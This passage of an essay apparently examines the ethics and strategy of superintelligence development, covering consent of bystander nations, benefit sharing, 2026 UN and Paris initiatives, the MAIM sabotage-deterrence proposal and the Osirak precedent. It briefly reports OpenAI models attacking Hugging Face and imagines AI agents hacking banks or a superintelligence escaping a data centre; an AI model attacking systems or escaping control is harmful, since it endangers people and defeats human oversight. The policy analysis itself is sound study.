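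But if A believes this about C, it has good reason to ask, because C might say yes. A government that refuses to ask usually suspects that the answer would be no. A could also have consulted C in 2024 without any delay. The reply does show that a condition of public agreement protects C only if it also binds B. If China went ahead alone and nothing else could stop it, holding A to that condition could leave C worse off, and the 2025 statement does not address that case.

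### Sharing the benefits

If A cannot get everyone's consent, it could still offer some of what consent is supposed to secure. Bostrom made the best-known proposal in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project to build superintelligence endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to it, so he thought fairness required at least giving everyone a share of the gains. AI companies might, for example, promise humanity all their profits above some very large amount. A trillion dollars a year, divided equally, would come to about $120 a person.

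Such a promise would make the exchange between A and C fairer, and it would mean far more to a family in a poor country than to one in California. It might also make the race less intense. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, pausing becomes easier when losing is less bad, and a rival that expects a share of the winnings has less to fear from losing.

A's promise to pay C would do nothing for C if the gamble failed, because extinction, unlike the damage from Nozick's factory, leaves nobody to pay. C would also have to trust A to keep the promise. A state with a decisive advantage could stop paying, and it could prevent any other country from building a superintelligence, which would leave C permanently dependent on A's generosity. On the domination account, this dependence is domination even if A is generous. C might also simply prefer not to take the risk, however large the possible benefit.

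### A seat at the table

Giving bystander countries a share in oversight would address that complaint more directly. Launching any system above a certain level of ability could require approval from a board of states, most of them with no AI programme. The board's inspectors could see the test results and question the engineers, and a large majority of its members could refuse permission. No single country could block the project, which would avoid the problem of 8 billion vetoes.

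A would worry that inspectors might pass its secrets to B. A could limit this risk by showing them how the system behaves in tests but not how it works, though they would then have to trust more of what A told them. A would also never agree to the board unless B submitted to it too. Even if both joined, the people of C would have a voice only through their government, and the board could still approve a launch that C had voted against.

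Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants narrower measures. allAfrica (2026) reports that she wants governments to buy a company's AI models only if they get a "kill switch" that can cut off their country's access in an emergency. She also thinks a company should pay if one of its AI agents hacks a bank in Barbados. These are sensible protections against the AI systems of 2026, but if a superintelligence escaped from a data centre in Texas, Barbados would still be in danger after cutting off its own access.

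### Publishing the risk

A could also publish its estimate of the danger and the evidence for it. If A's leaders put the risk at 1% and C's government puts it at 20%, C could then check A's evidence, and outsiders might find a mistake that frightened officials had missed. Publication has to come before any vote, because people can't give informed consent to a risk they have never heard of.

Publishing risk estimates is the least demanding of the three substitutes and the one companies have been most willing to accept, but it is also the weakest. A taxi passenger who learns that the driver puts the chance of a crash at 1% is better informed but still exposed to the risk. The developer would normally decide what was too sensitive to publish, and nobody yet has a test that reliably measures the chance of losing control, so a published figure could look more solid than it was.

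With all three measures in place, C would know the risk, have some power over it, and gain something if all went well. This would not amount to consent, since C could still end up on the losing side. No state has offered all three, but one that did could reasonably claim to have treated C as a party whose interests count.

### What governments asked for in 2026

Bystander governments became much more vocal in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. At that year's UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A UN scientific panel had just warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

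On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the head of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal that is open for others to sign. The signatories want mandatory testing before companies deploy their most advanced models, and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI passes certain levels of ability. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova signed along with Germany, Canada and Australia, but the United States and China did not.

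The institution the leaders describe could become the board on which C has a seat, though so far they only want to explore it. Their appeal doesn't mention superintelligence or ask for a ban.

Trump answered the next day, telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him as adding, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in". He has the right to decline a treaty on America's behalf. But if nobody outside the United States may have any control over American AI, people in C have only the protection Washington chooses to give them, which is what the domination argument objects to.

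On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI and asked for more international cooperation than Trump wanted. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This is fairly close to the first condition of the 2025 statement, except that Altman did not ask for a scientific consensus. He wanted people to remain at the centre of decisions about AI, but in Xinhua's account he did not propose requiring public agreement first.

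The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, including for the risk that humans lose control of them. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to work on rapid alerts about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training. Governments recognized that the law needs to settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders".

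That last clause matters to C, which would otherwise struggle to get compensation from anyone. But the governments only recognized the need and did not promise a law. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power. Among the substitutes for consent, the Paris Call does most for publication. It does little for oversight by bystander countries and promises them no share of the profits.

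The list of signatories is still growing. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) named six governments at first. The Dutch government's list has nine, including France, Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and Bahrain. Two weeks later Emmanuel Macron, the French president, spoke of 18 national leaders and 11 leaders from AI companies. He wants to make accepting the principles a condition for selling AI in a country's market, which would provide some of the enforcement that CeSIA found lacking.

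On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on member states to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He wants them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he believes countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it.

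Many of those countries are only beginning to take part. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at a July UN meeting on governing AI had never joined any discussion of AI before. Mottley said that small states often have no chance to help shape the rules that affect them. Sebastian Bastian, a minister from the Bahamas, had also asked in September for small island states to be included from the outset, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026).

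Most bystander governments seem to want more AI and more say over it, so it would be wrong to read all this as a refusal. The participants at Bridgetown asked for help to keep advanced AI under human control, but they also asked for computing power. Mottley wants every country to be able to build and use AI on its own terms. Neither Washington nor Beijing has asked these governments whether they would accept a risk of extinction to get superintelligence sooner.

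Guterres's framework could go ahead without the United States and China, as the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons did. Bystander countries would then have more influence over companies that want to sell to them, but none over a government project that sells nothing. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so persuading the two powers to join will be his successor's job.

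## Threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

Some governments may use force to stop a dangerous AI project if asking fails. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning that possibility into a system of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI.

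### How the threat would work

Suppose state B learns that state A is close to building superintelligence. B may be at A's mercy if A keeps control of it, and everyone, including B, is in danger if A loses control. Either way, B has a strong reason to disable the project before A finishes it. A can foresee this, so it has less reason to start a project it expects to lose. B faces the same threat from A, so neither dares to rush to build superintelligence.

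MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because B would act before A had attacked anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja 2025) defends the idea and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The difference matters morally because Kavka's nation could hope never to carry out its nuclear threat, but B might have to carry out some mild sabotage just to show that it was serious.

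The main trigger for sabotage would be what Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with hardly any human involvement. They think a state is most likely to gain a decisive advantage at that stage, and also to lose control. They want states to discuss such triggers beforehand, start with the mildest measures, and let others check what is happening in their data centres. They hope deterrence will hold for some years, until states can replace it with a verifiable agreement.

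MAIM is attractive to Country C because it is meant to slow down both powers, which would otherwise hurry to win the race.

### One chance in four

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps and gives each a rough probability. Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the state that might interfere:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (70%).
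- If so, China delays the American project by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60%).
- If that happens, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgements, and the result would be 39% if each were ten percentage points higher or 15% if each were ten points lower.

Delaney's figures also imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China interferes and the United States does *not* back down. That wouldn't always mean war, but it covers the cases people should fear most. On these numbers, sabotage leads to a confrontation twice for every three times it leads to restraint.

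Delaney distinguishes predicting that states will sabotage each other's projects from recommending that they do so. Whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would help researchers align AI, and how much worse a world dominated by one power would be than one shared by two. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one.

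### Would anyone be deterred?

A threat to destroy a project is a weak deterrent if destruction is the whole penalty. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja report this objection from two sets of critics. They answer that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, and that it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking anyone. That answer is reasonable, but it makes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a way to slow a race rather than prevent one.

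It is also hard to say when B should act. AI improves in many small steps, and A could enlarge its project a little at a time so that no single step seemed worth a crisis. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. Aircraft show up on radar, however, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's AI progress than the proposal assumes.

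Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, worries more about what would happen if states took the idea seriously. He works at RAND, an American research organization that advises the government on security. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. Each would watch the other with near paranoia, and a false alarm could start a war. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and in some fields before others, so there may never be a moment when one side is about to win everything.

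Hendrycks and Khoja say that much of this criticism is about racing, and that MAIM only gives some order to a danger that exists anyway. They are partly right. A frightened government might attack a rival's project even if no one had published a theory about it. But a doctrine under which such attacks are legitimate could make governments more willing to launch them.

### Preventing a monopoly, or keeping one

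*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash 2025), a RAND study, works through three scenarios and finds that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. According to *Import AI 430* (Clark 2025), the study considers how large and lasting a shift in power a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead.

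Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that teaching officials how powerful AI could become might make them more careful with it but also more willing to attack. This complicates the case for publishing risk estimates, because figures that inform C might also persuade B to strike.

Burdette and Demelash's other main finding weakens the moral case for MAIM. They think an attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as a way for threatened states to resist a bid for total power, but the state with the most reason to attack may be the one making that bid.

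Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war is hard to predict. They find it difficult to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, especially while many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction, but they add that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. They also warn that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

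### "An act of aggression"

Hendrycks and Khoja think states would be within their rights to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project. They write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could be an act of war, and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence.

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 essay, goes further. It appeared shortly after a *Time* magazine article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, discussed bombing data centres. Its section on misalignment objects, much as the stranger in the taxi did, to having one's life staked without being asked. The essay adds that a share of the benefits would not excuse this. Someone who drugs a short-sighted man in an alley and performs laser surgery on his eyes has wronged him, even if he wakes up with perfect sight.

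The essay's more unusual claim is that a well-aligned AI would also feel like an attack, because it would faithfully follow its maker's values and could impose them everywhere. In the essay's thought experiment, you have such an AI, ready to start at the push of a button. All eight billion people walk past you one by one. Each hears what the AI will do and receives a gun, with permission to shoot you if that is the only way to stop you. The author guesses that you would be dead before the hundredth person. Some would shoot to protect their religion, others because they think work or death gives life its meaning.

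A commenter replied that the basic argument also applies to industrialization. Factories and railways overturned the lives of people who had never agreed to them, and in some sense it might even be right to call that aggression. But stopping industrialization would probably have been a mistake, because technological progress has improved people's lives so much. The commenter also doubted that one maker's values would win, because customers would prefer a rival AI that did what they wanted.

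The reply answers the claim about aligned AI well. Feeling attacked helps explain why people might fight, but it doesn't show that they have a right to. A dictator may feel that a free press in the next country threatens everything he stands for, but he has no right to bomb its printing works. An aligned superintelligence would give others a reason to use force if its owner used it to coerce them or was plainly about to, but the mere prospect of a new world they don't want isn't enough.

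But the commenter explicitly set alignment aside, so the reply does not address the half of the essay about alignment. Industrialization had no single moment when it might have killed everyone.

### When may people resist a risk by force?

Smith argued that if someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man, a third party may use force to stop him. It would be strange if the sleeping man were not allowed to do the same on waking. So using force against a risk can be permissible even when the harm would probably not have happened.

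Driving also puts people at risk, but that doesn't make it permissible to shoot motorists. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a careful driver whose car goes out of control through bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may defend herself even if this kills the driver, because he chose to drive knowing that something like this could happen. It would have been wrong for her to shoot him an hour earlier as he backed out of his garage, because the risk was then tiny and was part of an arrangement that benefits her too.

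A's project lies somewhere between the revolver and the car in the garage. If A's leaders know the project has a substantial chance of killing everyone, and continue without asking anybody, they are much more responsible for the danger than the careful driver is. They then have little claim to have their computers protected, since it is proper to switch off a machine that endangers everyone. The leaders, and perhaps the senior engineers, may also have made themselves liable to some force, but a night cleaner at the data centre has not, and neither have the patients of a hospital that relies on the same computers.

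B also doesn't have to show that A is hostile. Walzer's test of "sufficient threat" requires a clear intention to injure, which is rarely evident from an AI programme. That requirement makes sense if B fears domination, because A would have to choose to dominate, but a misaligned AI could kill people whatever A intended.

There is one small legal precedent for using force against a danger that nobody intended. In 1967 a Liberian tanker, the *Torrey Canyon*, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began to leak oil. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The International Law Commission later discussed this as an example of necessity and noted that no state had protested. Attacking A's data centre would differ because it would be a working facility on A's own soil and the danger would still be a forecast, whereas the tanker was already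 wrecked and its oil was already on the water.

### Osirak

Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor is a closer comparison. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, which France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician died. Israel said it had acted in self-defence. It believed that Saddam Hussein meant to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs to use against Israel. It also argued that it could not wait until the reactor was running, because bombing it then might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

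The same reasoning would lead B to act early, because stopping a superintelligence would be easiest and safest before anyone had switched it on. But the evidence of danger is also weakest then.

On 19 June the UN Security Council, including the United States, rejected Israel's claim of self-defence and unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Sierra Leone's delegate answered the claim with Webster's words from the *Caroline* case. The Council pointed out that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors but imposed no penalty.

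Many people decided after the 1991 Gulf War that Israel had been right. Iraq had invaded Kuwait and fired missiles at Israeli cities, and they were relieved that Saddam had no nuclear bomb. Inspectors then discovered how hard he had been trying to get one.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources for a study published in 2011, found that the strike forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path but also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French staff and international inspectors could have noticed an attempt. After the attack Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, and a decade later it was close to being able to build a weapon. A defender of the strike can reply that Saddam would have wanted the bomb sooner or later, and might have had both the plutonium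 and uranium routes open to him by 1990. Nobody can rule that out, but the attack destroyed a reactor that outsiders could monitor and made Iraq more determined to pursue a programme hidden from them.

A strike on an AI project could easily have the same result. A's engineers would keep their knowledge, and a government that had hesitated to take over its AI companies would have a strong justification for doing so. But large data centres are harder to hide than uranium equipment, so for now A would find it harder than Iraq did to restart in secret.

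Two differences make Osirak an easier case than AI. Israel attacked a country that had no nuclear weapons and was busy fighting Iran. Israel also feared a weapon that somebody would have to decide to use, whereas B might fear an accident that would kill A's people too. In principle, that shared danger gives A and B a reason to negotiate before anyone attacks.

### What could B try first?

B cannot pass the necessity test if a milder alternative would work. Much recent writing on alternatives deals with the fear of domination. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. It might make public promises, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. The obstacles they identify are that a reckless government could fake restraint until it was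 too powerful to punish, and that a sincere one could change its mind or lose an election.

No promise would fully reassure China if it were certain that the United States would soon have overwhelming power and wanted to use it. But Patell and Guest point out that China is unlikely to be certain of either. The promises might only need to lower China's fear enough to make war look like the worse choice, and to hold until China caught up.

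Mazarr proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each makes its own society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), similarly argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or hold others back.

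Experts disagree about whether states should protect their data centres. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash favour spreading them out and strengthening them, so that an attack would achieve less. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see this as preparation for a rush to build superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if projects could withstand every kind of sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile attacks. Protection therefore makes a small attack less likely but might make a large one more likely. It also makes an AI that has escaped human control harder to shut down from outside, which is bad for C.

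None of these measures does much about misalignment. A's promise not to dominate anyone is worthless if A isn't in control of its superintelligence, and stronger power grids would hardly stop a superintelligence. The milder ways to reduce that danger are inspection, shared safety research and an agreement to slow down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds in a game-theory model that shared risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Delaney thinks that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own programme in return for American ones. B should offer such a deal before it does anything else. If B is racing too, the simplest way for it to reduce the danger is to stop racing.

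### The attacker's own gamble

An attack on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman point out that B might think it could keep a conflict limited, particularly if it avoided nuclear weapons, and so be more willing to attack. B could be wrong, and most of the people who starved after a nuclear war would be in countries like C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B's attack has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion people, which is 100 million expected deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, each percentage point of extinction risk adds 80 million expected deaths, so the attack saves lives on balance only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points.

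If A's project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, B must count only the part of that risk that its attack would remove. If A rebuilds within a year and takes the same 10% gamble in greater secrecy, the attack has removed none of the risk and may have added to it. The attack would pass the test if it led to a lasting agreement or gave researchers time to solve problems that they would not otherwise have solved. B would therefore need a plan for what happens afterwards, and Israel's experience suggests that attackers get this part wrong.

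Someone who also counts future generations would set a lower bar, perhaps so low that anyone with a gloomy forecast could justify a war.

B might say that it was acting for C, whose people A had endangered without their consent. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered a similar claim by the United States, which said it had used force against Nicaragua partly to defend El Salvador. The Court held that one state may not use force in another's defence unless the victim has declared itself under attack and asked for help. B should not claim to speak for C unless C has asked for its help, and even then B's action might be unlawful, because C has suffered no armed attack.

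The Security Council could fill this gap. It may authorize force against a threat to peace before anyone has attacked, and it represents more countries than B does. But if A and B are the United States and China, either can veto a resolution. The General Assembly could recommend action by a two-thirds vote. That would give B a better claim to be acting for others, but still not a legal right to attack.

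C might not ask B for help. Its people might prefer a 10% risk from A's AI to B's attack, especially if they suspected that B mainly wanted to win. If C did ask, its neighbours would face the nuclear danger without having asked for B's help. B objects that A is gambling with the lives of people it never consulted, so B cannot consistently gamble with the same lives on its own authority unless it can show that its gamble leaves them much safer.

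Brief electronic sabotage that killed nobody would come closest to being justified, but it would also delay A's project the least, and A might mistake it for the start of a war. B's case would be far stronger if it had already halted its own project and let outsiders verify the halt. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council asked Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection, but Israel never placed its main reactor, at Dimona, under international safeguards.
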